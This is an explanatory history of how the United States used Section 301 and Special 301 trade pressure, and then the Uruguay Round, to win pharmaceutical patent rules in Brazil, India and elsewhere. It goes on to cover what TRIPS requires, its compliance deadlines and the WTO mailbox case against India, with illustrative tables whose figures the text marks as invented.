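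Brazil argued that the duties were illegal under the GATT. It said in its complaint (GATT 1988) that the United States had refused to consult after the July announcement because no measures yet existed, even though Brazilian exporters were already suffering. Drahos and Braithwaite think most Section 301 actions would have broken GATT rules.

*Brazil Expected to Move GATT Over U.S. Actions* (Raghavan, 1988) described the duties as also being a clear effort to make Brazil change its position in the wider trade talks. Brazil and India were leading the opposition to patent rules in the GATT. If Brazil changed its own law first, it would have less reason to oppose the same rules in the talks, and India would lose an ally.

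In March 1989 the new US Trade Representative, Carla Hills, testified that the United States did not intend to lift the duties until Brazil provided patents on medicines. On 26 June 1990 Brazil announced that its president would seek a patent law and send a bill to its congress by March 1991. The United States lifted the duties that July, without waiting for the bill. Brazil did not pass the law until 1996, after another Section 301 investigation in 1993 and after the TRIPS Agreement had been signed.

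The duties led to a promise after 20 months, but the law took almost six more years, so the duties can't have been its only cause. The promise may also have had other causes. Brazil had abolished its quantitative limits on imports in March 1990, which suggests its government was opening the economy more generally, although the United States had been pressing for that too.

The dispute has continued even though the duties and the law are no longer in force. *US pharma, Brazilian IP groups differ on US tariff response* (Robertson, 2026) reports that American drug industry groups were again urging punitive action against Brazil in July 2026, after a new Section 301 investigation.

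### Special 301 and the countries that held out

Congress passed the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act in August 1988, after Reagan's finding against Brazil but before he imposed the duties. Its "Special 301" provisions require USTR to review other countries' intellectual property protection every year and to name the worst offenders as priority foreign countries. USTR puts countries with lesser problems on a watch list or a priority watch list. Under the original timetable, USTR normally had to open an investigation within 30 days of naming a priority foreign country, decide within six months whether to act, and carry out any action within another 30 days.

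USTR thus lost some of its freedom to overlook a country for diplomatic reasons. It could still choose which countries to name, and the choice was wide because, it said in 1989, no foreign country met every American standard. That year it put 17 trading partners on the watch list and eight on the priority watch list. In November it moved South Korea, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia down to the watch list for making significant progress (USTR, 1990). Brazil, India, China and Thailand stayed on the priority watch list.

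Drahos and Braithwaite describe governments rushing to amend a law or jail a few more people for copying before each annual review. The reviews therefore produced many small changes, but some governments still refused to grant patents on medicines.

| Country | Section 301 cases on intellectual property, 1985 to 1994 | Trade penalty | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1985 | None | Agreed in 1986 to patent medicines |
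| Taiwan | 1992 | None | Agreed to stronger patent protection within a week |
| Thailand | 1990, 1991 | $165 million in preferences, 1989 | Considerable progress by 1994, according to USTR |
| Brazil | 1985, 1987, 1993 | Duties on $39 million of goods, 1988 to 1990 | Promised a law in 1990 and passed it in 1996 |
| Argentina | 1988 | None | Offered in 1989 to address drug patents, which were still unavailable in 1997 |
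| India | 1991 | $80 million in preferences, 1992 | Still refused patents on medicines in 1994 |

The seventh target was China, which faced cases in 1991 and 1994. Several other governments changed their laws without a formal investigation. USTR (1994) credited Colombia, Egypt, Honduras, Poland, Russia and Venezuela with new or stronger laws, but did not separate patents from copyright and trademarks, so this source doesn't show how many of them had begun to grant patents on medicines.

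Argentina's case shows that a promise might achieve little. American drug makers withdrew their petition in September 1989 because Argentina seemed willing to deal with the issue. Eight years later, USTR (1997) was still complaining that Argentina would not grant drug patents until November 2000. Okediji, in *Back to Bilateralism?*, observes that American pressure raised standards in many developing countries, but that there was no formal mechanism for enforcing what those countries had agreed to.

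Section 301 also had a mixed record outside intellectual property. Between 1975 and 1994 it brought improvements in less than half of all cases, and in less than a fifth of those where the United States retaliated. Governments that threats could sway gave way early, so the United States ended up retaliating against the most stubborn ones, and the lower figure therefore doesn't prove that retaliation backfired.

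### When does a government give way?

Drahos and Braithwaite describe Brazil's choice as a comparison of costs and benefits, which a simple formula can make precise. A government yields when

(p − q) × L + B > C

Here L is what the country would lose if the United States imposed sanctions. The chance of sanctions is p if the government refuses and q if it complies, so complying avoids an expected trade loss of (p − q) × L. B is the value of any benefits on offer, and C is the cost of the new rule, such as higher drug prices and lost business for local copyists, minus any gains from stronger patents.

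Suppose the United States threatens $1 billion of exports from each of two countries. The first is a small exporter that would struggle to find other buyers. The second has a large home market that could absorb most of the goods, but it also has more patients and a bigger copying industry. The numbers are invented, and the sums are in millions of dollars a year.

| | Small exporter | Large, self-sufficient economy |
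|---|---|---|
| Loss if sanctions come (L) | 400 | 150 |
| Chance of sanctions after refusing (p) | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of sanctions after complying (q) | 10% | 10% |
| Expected loss avoided | 200 | 45 |
| Benefits offered (B) | 30 | 30 |
| Cost of the new rule (C) | 120 | 800 |
| Result | 230 > 120, so it yields | 75 < 800, so it refuses |

A more believable threat would not persuade the large country to comply. Even if it were certain to face sanctions for refusing and certain to avoid them by complying, it would gain only $180 million by complying. The United States would have to threaten far more of the country's trade or offer it something worth several hundred million dollars.

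The formula also shows that a government can weaken its own threats by continually making new complaints, because other countries may then doubt that complying will protect them from sanctions. If the small exporter expected a 50 percent chance of sanctions even after changing its law, complying would reduce its expected losses by only 40. Adding the 30 in benefits gives 70, which is less than the 120 the law would cost, so the exporter would refuse.

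Brazil's behaviour roughly fits. The United States took almost a quarter of Brazil's trade, but the duties applied to only $39 million of it. American drug makers claimed to be losing $100 million to $150 million a year in Brazil. Those losses are a poor measure of what patents would have cost Brazilians, and the industry had a motive to exaggerate. But if patents would have cost Brazilians even half the lower figure, the duties alone were not enough to make a patent law worthwhile. Brazil gave up much less by promising a law, and in 1990 that was enough for the United States to remove the duties.

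The same reasoning explains how deals with single countries helped bring about a general one. Once Korea had agreed to patent medicines, a treaty requiring it to do so added little to C. A former American negotiator told Drahos and Braithwaite that each bilateral deal brought a country so much closer to TRIPS that "accepting TRIPS was no big deal".

Governments that had not yet changed their laws had another reason to sign. Brazil and India began the talks believing that if they kept patent rules out of the GATT, the subject would stay at WIPO, where they could also block new rules. Sell argues that by the late 1980s their real choice was between the GATT and Special 301. They hoped that common rules would end the American threats, which would mean a lower q. The GATT talks could also raise B, because they covered farm goods and textiles.

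The formula leaves out domestic politics and principle. It gives all gains and losses equal weight, but an exporter facing ruin will usually lobby a government harder than patients who might pay more for medicine in ten years. On principle, Sell reports that India and Brazil had deep philosophical objections to the American approach. Both omissions would make a government's decision harder to predict from trade figures alone.

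### Market size or domestic institutions

Scholars disagree about why the United States got its way. In a 2007 study of global regulation, the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that a state's bargaining strength comes from the size of its domestic market. On this view, other governments gave way because they depended on American customers.

Sell objects that the United States already had a huge market when it failed to get a GATT code against counterfeiting in 1979 and failed to strengthen the Paris Convention in the early 1980s. In Sell's view, it succeeded later because Congress and USTR built a system for threatening to restrict particular countries' access to that market. The system also gave American negotiators years of practice and expert advice from industry, while some of the officials they faced did not fully understand what they were signing.

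The timing only partly supports Sell, who emphasizes the 1988 act. Korea gave way two years before the act, and Reagan ruled against Brazil a month before it became law. The 1984 amendments fit the dates better. But the American trade deficit also soared in the 1980s, which made sanctions more popular at home, and Hong notes that debt crises led many developing countries to look for growth through exports, which made sanctions more frightening abroad. Comparing the years before and after 1984 can't separate the effects of these changes from those of the new laws.

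Market size alone doesn't explain why the campaign for patent rules in the GATT started in Washington. Europe and Japan also had large markets, but in 1986 neither was pressing for such rules, and Yeutter blamed a lack of demand from their companies. European firms had to work through national federations and official committees, whereas Pratt could advise USTR directly.

Market size helps explain which countries gave way. All the countries in the table faced the same American laws, but Korea and Taiwan, which relied heavily on exports, settled without losing any trade, while India held out even after losing trade preferences. Argentina fits less well because it was much smaller than India but still delayed for years. Sell accepts that market size mattered but argues that it was not enough.

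A German threat led Switzerland to extend patents to chemistry in 1907, though Germany had nothing like Special 301. This suggests that such institutions make the most difference when a country is pressing many others at once, rather than threatening one small neighbour. The United States was trying to change the laws of dozens of countries, many of them far away and some of them large, so it needed officials to monitor them and companies willing to supply complaints year after year.

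## Moving patent negotiations from WIPO to the GATT, 1982 to 1994

Tariff threats could change patent laws one country at a time. To get every country to adopt the same rules, the United States took its proposals to the GATT rather than WIPO, even though WIPO already had the experts. Mogens Peter Carl, the European Community's chief negotiator on the subject, later called the move a "takeover bid". *The Making of the TRIPS Agreement* (Watal and Taubman 2015) collects his account and those of other officials who took part. The officials wrote about twenty years later for a book published by the WTO, so they may remember the talks as fairer than they were. But they were in the closed meetings, and they disagree with one another on several points.

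### Why the GATT suited the United States

| | WIPO | GATT |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Most countries, including the Soviet Union | Fewer countries, without the Soviet Union or China |
| Decisions | One vote each, with rich and poor countries in separate blocs | Consensus, usually after talks in small groups |
| Subjects open to bargaining | Intellectual property | Farm goods, textiles, tariffs, services and others |
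| Penalty for breaking the rules | A court case, which no member had ever brought | Loss of trade concessions |

Voting power mattered less than what a country risked by holding out. Developing countries had a majority at WIPO, but the failed conference of 1980 to 1984 had shown that neither side could rewrite the Paris Convention without the other. A determined minority could hold out in the GATT too, but a country that did so on patents risked losing the gains it hoped for in farm goods and textiles.

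Negotiating many subjects together also weakened the blocs. Thomas Cottier, who led the Swiss negotiators, recalls in Watal and Taubman that WIPO's standing groups of rich and poor countries did not last beyond the early stages of the GATT talks. India sided with Canada against the United States and the European Community on patents, but it was closer to the United States on copyright. India and the Community both disagreed with Canada and the United States on geographical indications, which are names such as Champagne that tie a product to a place.

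The move also changed who negotiated. Patent officials usually represented their countries at WIPO, while trade ministries ran the GATT talks. Sell cites a former lawyer at the US Trade Representative's office who thought American trade officials should lead such discussions abroad because they had more power to change policy than patent and copyright administrators did.

American lawyers mentioned sanctions most often as an advantage of the GATT, but in 1986 sanctions were weaker than their reputation suggested. A government could ask the other GATT members for permission to withdraw trade concessions from a country that broke the rules. Since the members decided by consensus, the offender could block the request. Sanctions became dependable only because the round of talks that produced TRIPS also removed this veto.

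The old GATT said little about intellectual property, though its panels had already ruled on it. In the 1980s the European Community brought two complaints against the United States. One was about a law that kept out certain copyright works unless they had been printed in America, and the other was about the special procedure American firms used to block imports that infringed their patents. In January 1989 a GATT panel found that the procedure treated foreign goods worse than American ones in six ways, most of which the United States could not justify. Adrian Otten, the GATT official who was secretary to both panels, thinks the patent case showed that trade judges could handle complicated patent questions.

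### From fake jeans to patents

The first American proposal covered trademarks, not patents. Levi Strauss wanted to stop imports of counterfeit jeans, and other makers of branded goods joined its campaign. In 1978, near the end of an earlier round of GATT talks, the United States proposed a code under which customs officers would seize goods with fake trademarks at the border. Only the European Community supported the code by the end of the round in 1979, and the proposal failed.

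The United States tried again in 1982, this time with Canada and Japan as well. GATT ministers agreed only to study the matter. In 1985 an expert group reported that trade in counterfeits was growing and that governments had a case for acting together, but its members could not agree that the GATT was the right place to do so. Seven years of effort had produced a study of counterfeiting, the easiest part of the subject because hardly any government defends fake trademarks.

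In April 1986 the United States asked for an agreement on how far countries must protect patents, copyright and other rights, in addition to the code it already wanted. Later that month ministers from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed to include intellectual property in the next round as long as the talks kept to its "trade-related aspects", a phrase that is now part of the full name of TRIPS.

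Ministers opened the new round at Punta del Este, Uruguay, in September 1986. Smaller rich countries and the less hostile developing countries had worked out a compromise text on intellectual property in talks hosted by Colombia and Switzerland. Under its first paragraph, negotiators were to clarify existing GATT rules and "elaborate as appropriate new rules and disciplines". Under the second, they were to develop rules on trade in counterfeit goods. The third provided that the talks would not prejudice work at WIPO and elsewhere.

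The United States took the first paragraph as permission to negotiate a full agreement on intellectual property. Developing countries answered that they had agreed only to rules on counterfeits, and they held to this position for more than two years. The wording does not settle the argument. If the ministers had meant only counterfeits, they would hardly have needed the first paragraph. But that paragraph does not mention minimum standards for patents, and a government could reasonably think that "as appropriate" left it free to refuse. Otten considers the paragraph on counterfeits the only reasonably clear part of the mandate.

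This ambiguity probably made the talks possible, because in 1986 Brazil and India would not have accepted a mandate to write patent standards, and the United States would not have been satisfied with one that ruled them out. Even the European Commission was reluctant to accept the text, according to Carl, and the Community did not support negotiating on standards until mid-1988.

### How the mandate grew, 1987 to 1989

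Cottier describes the first years as a "dialogue of the deaf". Rich countries argued that weak protection distorted trade, and poor countries replied that strong protection would create monopolies and send their money abroad. Cottier says neither side had solid evidence.

The outcome was still open in October 1987, when Switzerland proposed general principles and a list of practices that harm trade. If a country engaged in one of these practices, its trading partners could have complained under existing GATT rules that it had undermined the benefits they expected from earlier trade deals. Governments would not have had to adopt common standards. Other negotiators thought a list was not enough, and the next proposals were for minimum standards instead.

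By the time ministers reviewed the whole round at Montreal in December 1988, positions had begun to shift, especially among developing countries that relied on exports. The United States had just created Special 301 and had imposed its duties on Brazil five weeks before the meeting. Developing countries could also see more clearly what they might gain on farm goods and textiles, and rich countries told them to expect nothing on either without an agreement on intellectual property. A Turkish minister, Yusuf Ozal, drafted a compromise, but some delegations thought the talks were moving too fast. The meeting broke down when Latin American farm exporters decided that the offers on agriculture were too small.

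In April 1989, governments agreed on a text close to Ozal's. Developing countries accepted negotiations on standards, domestic enforcement and dispute settlement, so the opponents of patent rules in the GATT had lost the argument over what to negotiate five years before the final agreement was signed. In return, governments promised to consider the development aims behind national laws and stressed that disputes should be settled through multilateral procedures. Japan also wanted this last point, which referred to unilateral action by the United States. Governments left open whether the GATT or another organization would administer the result, a question the negotiators called "GATTability".

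### Drafting the agreement, 1990 to 1994

Sixteen countries and groups of countries made detailed proposals in 1989 and early 1990, and GATT staff compared them with the existing treaties in long tables. Trade officials who knew little about patents learned the subject this way. The rich countries then tried to write a joint draft, but they disagreed on too many points, so several submitted their own. The European Community submitted its draft first, in March 1990, and the United States followed on 11 May.

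On 14 May twelve developing countries, including Argentina, Brazil, India and Nigeria, submitted a draft, which Pakistan and Zimbabwe also sponsored. China was among the twelve, although it had not yet joined the GATT. The draft came late and responded to proposals that others had written. Until then these countries had mostly tried to keep patent standards out of the negotiations, but now they were arguing over what the standards should be and who should administer them. Some still wanted the GATT to handle only counterfeits and copyright piracy at the border and leave the rest to another organization.

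Lars Anell, the Swedish diplomat who chaired the group, combined the drafts in June 1990. Where countries disagreed, he printed their rival wordings in square brackets. Later versions no longer showed who had proposed what, which presumably made it easier for delegates to accept a phrase without appearing to give in to its sponsor. By the end of November the negotiators had removed many of the brackets, but about 25 important issues remained, including most of the key questions on patents.

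Ministers met in Brussels that December to finish the round, and the talks again collapsed over agriculture. Argentina's minister then burst into the room where officials were working on intellectual property and made them stop.

Work resumed in the autumn of 1991. Anell often met with ten rich and ten developing countries together, and with smaller groups on the hardest questions. Medicines were the hardest, because several countries relied on copies of drugs that others had patented. Carl credits India's decision to accept patents on medicines with saving the negotiations. Countries that did not yet grant such patents would have ten years to introduce them. Canada also depended on a generic drug industry. Its delegates sat in Geneva until one in the morning while their cabinet discussed the text at dinnertime in Ottawa.

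The negotiators finished in the early hours of 19 December. The next day Arthur Dunkel, the GATT's director-general, published a draft of all the agreements in the round. Many accounts describe the draft as a settlement that Dunkel imposed, but John Gero, Canada's negotiator, insists that governments had already negotiated 95 percent of the part on intellectual property. Otten says Anell had to decide only three points himself, including the length of the transition periods. Governments had discussed all the wording, but Otten also says that they had not explicitly agreed on everything to do with drug patents, and that for many of them agreement depended on the rest of the round.

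Disputes over agriculture and other subjects then held up the round for nearly two years. In the autumn of 1993 the United States asked for five changes to the text on intellectual property, including protection for drugs already under development and stronger protection for the results of drug trials. Many other governments also disliked parts of the text, but they feared that reopening it would undo the deal. They agreed to only two changes. One, which the United States had requested late in the talks, limited compulsory licences on semiconductor technology. The other postponed complaints against policies that break no rule. Canada feared such complaints might be used against its controls on drug prices. Ministers signed the agreements in Marrakesh, Morocco, on 15 April 1994.

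### The package rule

After the previous round ended in 1979, GATT members could sign some of the new codes and ignore others. Under that system, India could have accepted the new rules on textiles and stayed out of TRIPS. The Uruguay Round removed this choice by requiring any government joining the WTO to accept almost every agreement in the package. *Revisiting the TRIPS negotiations* (Taubman and Watal, 2015) calls TRIPS an integral part of this "single undertaking".

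The drafters made sure that countries could not refuse the package and rely on the old GATT instead. They wrote a new version of the GATT into the WTO agreement and made it legally separate from the original. The United States and the European Community could then join the WTO and withdraw from the old GATT, which ended their promises under it. A country that stayed outside the WTO would remain a member of the old agreement but lose its guaranteed access to the two largest markets.

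Suppose India had stayed out and Thailand had joined. The United States could have raised its tariff on Indian shirts to any level without breaking a promise, while Thai shirts kept the lower rate. India could have asked for a separate trade deal, but it would have negotiated alone, and the United States could have made drug patents a condition.

The creation of the WTO also settled the argument over whether intellectual property belonged in the GATT. TRIPS became one of several agreements under the WTO, alongside the new GATT and an agreement on services, and a single system settles disputes under all of them. New Zealand, Colombia and Uruguay had suggested adapting the GATT's dispute procedure to intellectual property. Other countries had wanted a separate procedure that relied on conciliation and allowed no retaliation. The final system allows retaliation across subjects, so a country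 that fails to protect patents may face higher tariffs on its steel, for example.

### Whose rules became the text

Businesses had a complete proposal ready before most governments did. In June 1988, American, European and Japanese business groups published a paper setting out what each kind of intellectual property right should cover and how courts should enforce it. Cottier writes that many of its formulations influenced the official proposals or were included in them directly. He wanted strong drug patents for Swiss companies, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the lobby's influence.

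Other parts of TRIPS came from national laws. The United States protected software by copyright, while France had a special system. Carl favoured special rules because he thought that software was closer to an industrial invention than to a novel, and that copyright gave software owners too much control. He was in "the minority of one", even within the European Community, and TRIPS adopted copyright.

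Canada's practice shaped the clause on patents for living things. The United States had granted a patent on the Harvard mouse, which was genetically altered for cancer research, and other countries disagreed about whether to allow such patents. Gero recalls that after long arguments, the delegates compared their laws and found that the wording was very similar but that courts had interpreted it differently. They settled on language very close to what Canada used at the time.

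Sell describes TRIPS as an American policy applied on a larger scale, since it allows trade sanctions against countries that fail to protect intellectual property. That description fits the sanctions better than the detailed rules. The United States had to replace its patent term of 17 years from grant with the 20 years from filing that was already normal in Europe. The section on court procedures drew on principles common to the Anglo-American and continental legal traditions. For copyright, the negotiators built on the Berne Convention of 1886, which the United States joined only in 1989. Countries that adopted rules early had a better chance of supplying the wording, but the United States did not win every point despite having the largest market.

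Developing countries also won some points. Drug companies give regulators the results of expensive trials, and several rich countries wanted a fixed period in which competitors could not use these results to get copies approved. Developing countries, with New Zealand and others, kept any fixed period out of TRIPS, which requires protection only against "unfair commercial use". They also kept each country free to decide whether to allow imports of patented goods that the owner has sold more cheaply abroad. They avoided a duty to set up special courts for intellectual property, which would have taken judges and money from other work.

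Some of these gains came with conditions. The developing countries' draft contained a principle that governments may take measures to protect public health. Rich countries accepted it but added that the measures must be consistent with the rest of TRIPS. For example, a health ministry could cite the principle to explain why it had issued a compulsory licence, but could not use it to cancel every drug patent.

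Developing countries seem to have done best where rich countries were divided. New Zealand helped them on trial data, and Canada shared their worry about complaints against lawful policies. On enforcement, they obtained almost no significant change except the rule about special courts. This pattern rests on a handful of clauses and may partly reflect how much each side cared about them.

### Why the opponents signed

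India and Brazil opposed patent standards in the GATT in 1986 but signed them in 1994. Sell emphasizes American coercion, as do Drahos and Braithwaite. Otten gives more weight to what developing countries received in return, especially on farm goods and textiles. The fact that they signed is consistent with both explanations. The earlier example of a large, self-sufficient economy shows why. That economy had good reason to refuse American demands when complying brought benefits worth $75 million a year and cost $800 million. Suppose it now has to decide whether to join the WTO. The figures are again invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

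| Effect of joining instead of staying out | Value |
|---|---|
| Lower risk of American sanctions | 45 |
| New access for farm goods and textiles | 250 |
| Keeping the trade rights it already had | 600 |
| Total benefit | 895 |
| Cost of the new patent rules | 800 |

The country joins because 895 is more than 800. But it already had the trade rights before the talks began. Compared with the old GATT and no threat of sanctions, it has gained 250 and lost 800, so it is 550 worse off. If the new access were worth 900 instead, joining would leave it 100 better off. Telling coercion from exchange therefore requires comparing the value of the farm and textile concessions with the cost of patents. The negotiators had no reliable figures for either, so the evidence has to come from the order of events and the behaviour of particular countries.

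Several events support the idea of an exchange. The breakdown at Montreal left intellectual property, textiles and agriculture unresolved, and the April 1989 deal settled all three. When the farm talks failed in Brussels, Argentina's minister stopped the work on intellectual property, which he had little reason to do unless he saw intellectual property as a concession to offer in return. Rich countries also promised to end their system of textile restrictions by 2005, the same year in which the last developing countries had to start granting drug patents, and Otten says the dates were matched deliberately.

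Carl disagrees. He remembers mentioning agriculture to persuade other delegates, but he calls the idea of a specific trade-off crude and unrealistic. He thinks the negotiators mostly persuaded each other by argument. His account is good evidence that delegates did not trade a patent clause for a clothing quota. But ministers decided on the package as a whole, and they could link the subjects without any such trade in Carl's meetings. The Argentine minister's behaviour is hard to explain unless ministers did link them.

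The evidence for coercion is also strong. By 1989 the United States had imposed duties on Brazil and threatened other countries, and a country that refused a GATT agreement would have faced Special 301 on its own. At a reunion in 2015, some negotiators from developing countries told Carl that they had been under this pressure. But we can't tell from the timing how much the pressure mattered, because the duties on Brazil and the farm and textile offers came within months of each other.

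The hope of ending unilateral sanctions is better understood as one way in which coercion worked than as a separate reason for signing, as it is sometimes presented, because without the threats there would have been nothing to escape. That hope explains why developing countries cared so much about how TRIPS would settle disputes. If a panel had to rule before anyone retaliated, American officials could no longer both bring the accusation and decide the case. Even before the round ended, these hopes proved only partly justified. The United States withdrew trade preferences from India in 1992, although the draft of December 1991 already required patents on medicines.

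Several negotiators also point to the political mood of the time. Carl recalls the end of the East–West confrontation, the spread of democratic governments and a new openness to negotiation. Cottier stresses the fall of the Berlin Wall and the turn to market economics that followed. The Wall fell in November 1989, seven months after developing countries had agreed to negotiate on patent standards, so it cannot explain that decision, though it may well have made them more willing to accept strong rules in 1991. Otten's explanation fits the dates better because it includes the earlier success of exporting countries in East Asia, which other governments wanted to imitate.

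The package rule came later still. Negotiators drew up the plan for a new organization in the last days before the December 1991 draft, so the rule cannot be why anyone agreed to negotiate in 1989. But it explains why so few countries stayed out at the end. Many poor countries had little to fear from Special 301 and few textiles to sell, but nearly all wanted to keep their trade rights. Most likely, threats and the farm and textile offers together got India and Brazil to negotiate, and the package rule then made refusing the result too damaging for any country.

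Poor information among other governments also helped the rich countries, but it explains the weaker governments' concessions better than those of the leading opponents. A junior diplomat from a small mission might have to cover the whole round and argue about copyright with the head of the American copyright office. African countries other than Egypt, Nigeria and, early on, Zaire were largely absent from the inner circle. Sell stresses this lack of expertise but makes an exception for India and Brazil, which knew what they were giving up because they had long experience from the fight over the Paris Convention and had their own policies on patents and medicines.

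Cottier writes that the experts on the winning side set minimum standards but no maximum, and did not sufficiently foresee what would happen when countries later agreed to stronger protection in separate trade deals. Under TRIPS, a country that gives stronger protection to one partner's companies must generally give it to companies from every other WTO member, so a concession to the United States alone would also benefit Swiss and Japanese companies.

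## What TRIPS required and how far countries complied, 1995 to 2015

TRIPS took effect on 1 January 1995, when the WTO was established. No member may opt out of any article without the consent of the others. But members may choose how to write the rules into their own law, and many had years to do it.

### What the patent articles require

Article 27 placed the heaviest burden on countries that had refused to patent medicines. The WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (2017), which gives the amended text, requires members to grant patents "in all fields of technology", for products as well as processes, if the invention is new, involves an inventive step and has an industrial use. India's law did not comply because it protected ways of making a drug but not the drug itself.

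Members may still refuse some patents. They can exclude methods of surgery, treatment and diagnosis, so a hospital need not pay to use a new way of repairing a heart valve, although the manufacturer of an artificial valve can get a patent on it. They can also exclude plants and animals, but not micro-organisms, and if they don't patent new plant varieties they must protect them in some other way. Finally, they can refuse a patent when they need to keep an invention off the market to protect morality, health or the environment.

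Article 27 also forbids discrimination based on where an invention was made or whether the product is imported or made locally. The rule on imports puts in doubt the old requirements that owners work their patents locally. But TRIPS obliges members to follow the Paris Convention, which lets a government license a patent to others if the owner fails to work it. No WTO panel has decided how to reconcile the two rules.

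Under Article 28, the owner of a product patent has the usual exclusive rights and can also stop others from offering the product for sale. The owner of a process patent can stop others from using the process and from selling what it directly produces. Since an owner can rarely see how a rival makes its product, Article 34 requires countries to let courts order the rival to prove it used a different process.

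TRIPS required even the United States to change its law. *Domestic Implementation of International Obligations* (Hasson, 2002) explains that American patent owners could previously sue over a sale but not over an offer to sell. American law also began to accept evidence of inventive work done abroad. This mattered because the United States then gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first.

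Article 30 allows "limited exceptions" that don't unreasonably conflict with the normal use of the patent or harm the owner's legitimate interests. In 1997 the European Community challenged two exceptions in Canadian law. The first let makers of generic drugs produce a patented drug before the patent expired to run the tests that regulators require, so that they could have approval ready on the day it expired. The second let them stockpile the drug during the patent's last six months. In 2000 a WTO panel ruled that Article 30 permitted the first exception but not the second.

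Article 31 regulates how governments issue compulsory licences but doesn't restrict the grounds, except for semiconductors. Contrary to a common belief, a government doesn't need an emergency to issue one. Whoever wants the licence must first try to get the owner's permission on reasonable terms, though a government can skip this step in an emergency or for public non-commercial use. The government must consider each case separately, pay the owner adequately and allow an independent review. The licence must be non-exclusive, which rules out the exclusive licences developing countries had asked for at the failed Paris Convention conference. It must also mainly serve the domestic market. This made licences nearly useless to countries without drug factories until a later amendment, Article 31*bis*, let other countries manufacture for them.

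Article 33 sets a minimum term of 20 years from filing. If a patent office takes nine years to decide, the owner gets 11 years of protection. Canada's older patents lasted 17 years from grant, so those granted within three years of filing expired before the 20-year minimum. The United States complained, and in 2000 the WTO ruled that Canada had to lengthen the patents that fell short.

The enforcement articles require less for patents than for other rights. Courts must have the power to order an infringer to stop, to award damages and to act before a trial when delay would cause irreparable harm. But TRIPS requires criminal penalties only for deliberate trademark counterfeiting and copyright piracy on a commercial scale, and customs officers do not have to seize goods that infringe a patent. Under Article 41, a government does not have to spend more on enforcing these rights than on enforcing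 the law in general.

### What the text leaves open

TRIPS does not define "inventive step", except for a footnote saying that a country may take it to mean "non-obvious". Suppose a company files for a patent on a twice-daily heart drug in 1997 and obtains it, then applies in 2007 to patent a once-daily, slow-release tablet of the same drug. One country's patent office may refuse the second patent because it decides that any competent chemist would have thought of the tablet, while another country's office may grant a patent that lasts until 2027. Both countries comply with TRIPS, but in the second, rivals can sell only the twice-daily version between 2017 and 2027.

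In 2007, Reichman and Dreyfuss described the American standard as low and the Indian one as high, but noted that a US Supreme Court ruling that year appeared to have raised the American one. India also limited patents on new forms of known drugs. Hasson points out that TRIPS doesn't define "invention" either, so countries can disagree about whether a gene or a piece of software is an invention.

These choices are most useful to countries that can afford good lawyers. Reichman and Dreyfuss warn that using them requires a sophisticated legal system, and that even a country with no inventors must maintain a patent office and give foreign patent owners a way to enforce their rights. A small health ministry may find it easier to copy another country's patent law than to work out what it can leave out.

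### Deadlines

| Group | Patent rules in general | Product patents in fields previously excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | 1 January 1996 | 1 January 1996 |
| Former planned economies reforming their laws | 1 January 2000 | 1 January 2000 |
| Developing countries | 1 January 2000 | 1 January 2005 |
| Least developed countries, original deadline | 1 January 2006 | 1 January 2006 |
| Least developed countries, current deadline | 1 July 2034 | 1 July 2034 |

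The least developed countries are those the United Nations lists as the poorest and most vulnerable. The WTO Council for TRIPS's *Extension of the Transition Period Under Article 66.1* (2021), the third general extension, set their current deadline for complying with TRIPS. A country that leaves the list earlier loses the exemption at once. The countries had asked to keep it for twelve years after leaving, and the South Centre (2021), a research organization of developing countries, regretted that they did not get this. The rules on national treatment and equal treatment of all foreign countries have bound everyone since 1996.

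Medicines also have a separate exemption, which lasts until 1 January 2033. Intellectual Property Watch's *LDC Pharma IP Waiver Until 2033 Approved By WTO TRIPS Council* (2015) reports that the poorest countries wanted an exemption with no end date but accepted 2033 after two weeks of talks with the United States. Although the general exemption now lasts longer, the 2033 date still matters because the WTO tied another waiver to it. That waiver covers a duty in Article 70, which requires countries that don't patent medicines to accept patent applications for them anyway, even during the transition periods. Unless the WTO renews the waiver, the poorest countries will have this duty from 2033, a year and a half before they have to grant any patents.

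### The case against India

The duty to accept applications solved a problem that the delay created. A company that invented a drug in 1997 could not wait until 2005 to seek an Indian patent, because by then the drug would no longer be new. Under Article 70.8, it could file in India in March 1997, and the patent office would store the application unopened in what became known as the mailbox. From 2005, an examiner would judge whether the drug had been new in March 1997. A patent granted in 2007 would run until March 2017.

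Article 70.9 also entitled the company to exclusive sales in India sooner, for up to five years, if it had filed in the mailbox, obtained a patent and permission to sell the drug in another member country, and then obtained permission to sell it in India. The United States regarded these exclusive marketing rights as what developing countries gave in return for the longer delay.

India's first attempt at a mailbox for patent applications was lawful but temporary. According to the WTO Appellate Body's report, *India* (1997), the president issued an ordinance on 31 December 1994, while parliament was not sitting, and it expired the following March. A bill to replace it passed the lower house, but the upper house sent the bill to a committee, and it lapsed when parliament was dissolved in May 1996. Meanwhile, the government instructed the patent office to keep storing applications, but never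 showed the WTO's judges the text of these instructions.

The United States complained in July 1996. India replied that its mailbox for patent applications worked. By 15 October 1997 the patent office had received 1,924 applications, 531 of them from American applicants, and had rejected none. A minister had told parliament that the office would begin examining them after 1 January 2005.

In December 1997 the Appellate Body, which hears WTO appeals, ruled that India had broken Article 70.8. India had set up its mailbox for patent applications through a government instruction, which could not override an act of parliament. The Patents Act still required officials to send each application to an examiner and to refuse any patent on a medicine, so a rival drug maker could have asked an Indian court to throw the applications out. India's own expert group had advised that the mailbox needed a formal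 legal basis. The Appellate Body also ruled that India should have had a law providing for exclusive marketing rights since January 1995.

However, India won an important point of principle when the Appellate Body ruled that judges may not add words to a treaty. On that ground, it rejected the requirement, set by the panel that first heard the case, that India remove any reasonable doubt that the stored applications would lead to valid patents. It also rejected the panel's view that TRIPS protected companies' "legitimate expectations" about competition. In the WTO's *Minutes of Meeting* (1998), India's representative welcomed this but objected that the judges had given no weight to how the mailbox worked in practice. The objection has some force, since no applicant had yet lost anything through the stored applications. But a company deciding whether to spend years developing a drug for India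 had reason to want more assurance than an unpublished instruction gave.

The two governments then argued about how long India could take to comply. SUNS (1998), a trade newsletter, reported that an American official suggested another presidential ordinance. They settled on a deadline of 19 April 1999, by which time the European Community had won a parallel case. India passed its law on 26 March 1999, and WIPO's *The Patents (Amendment) Act, 1999* (1999) records that it was backdated to 1 January 1995. The breach had lasted more than four years, but India faced no penalty because WTO remedies do not compensate for past harm.

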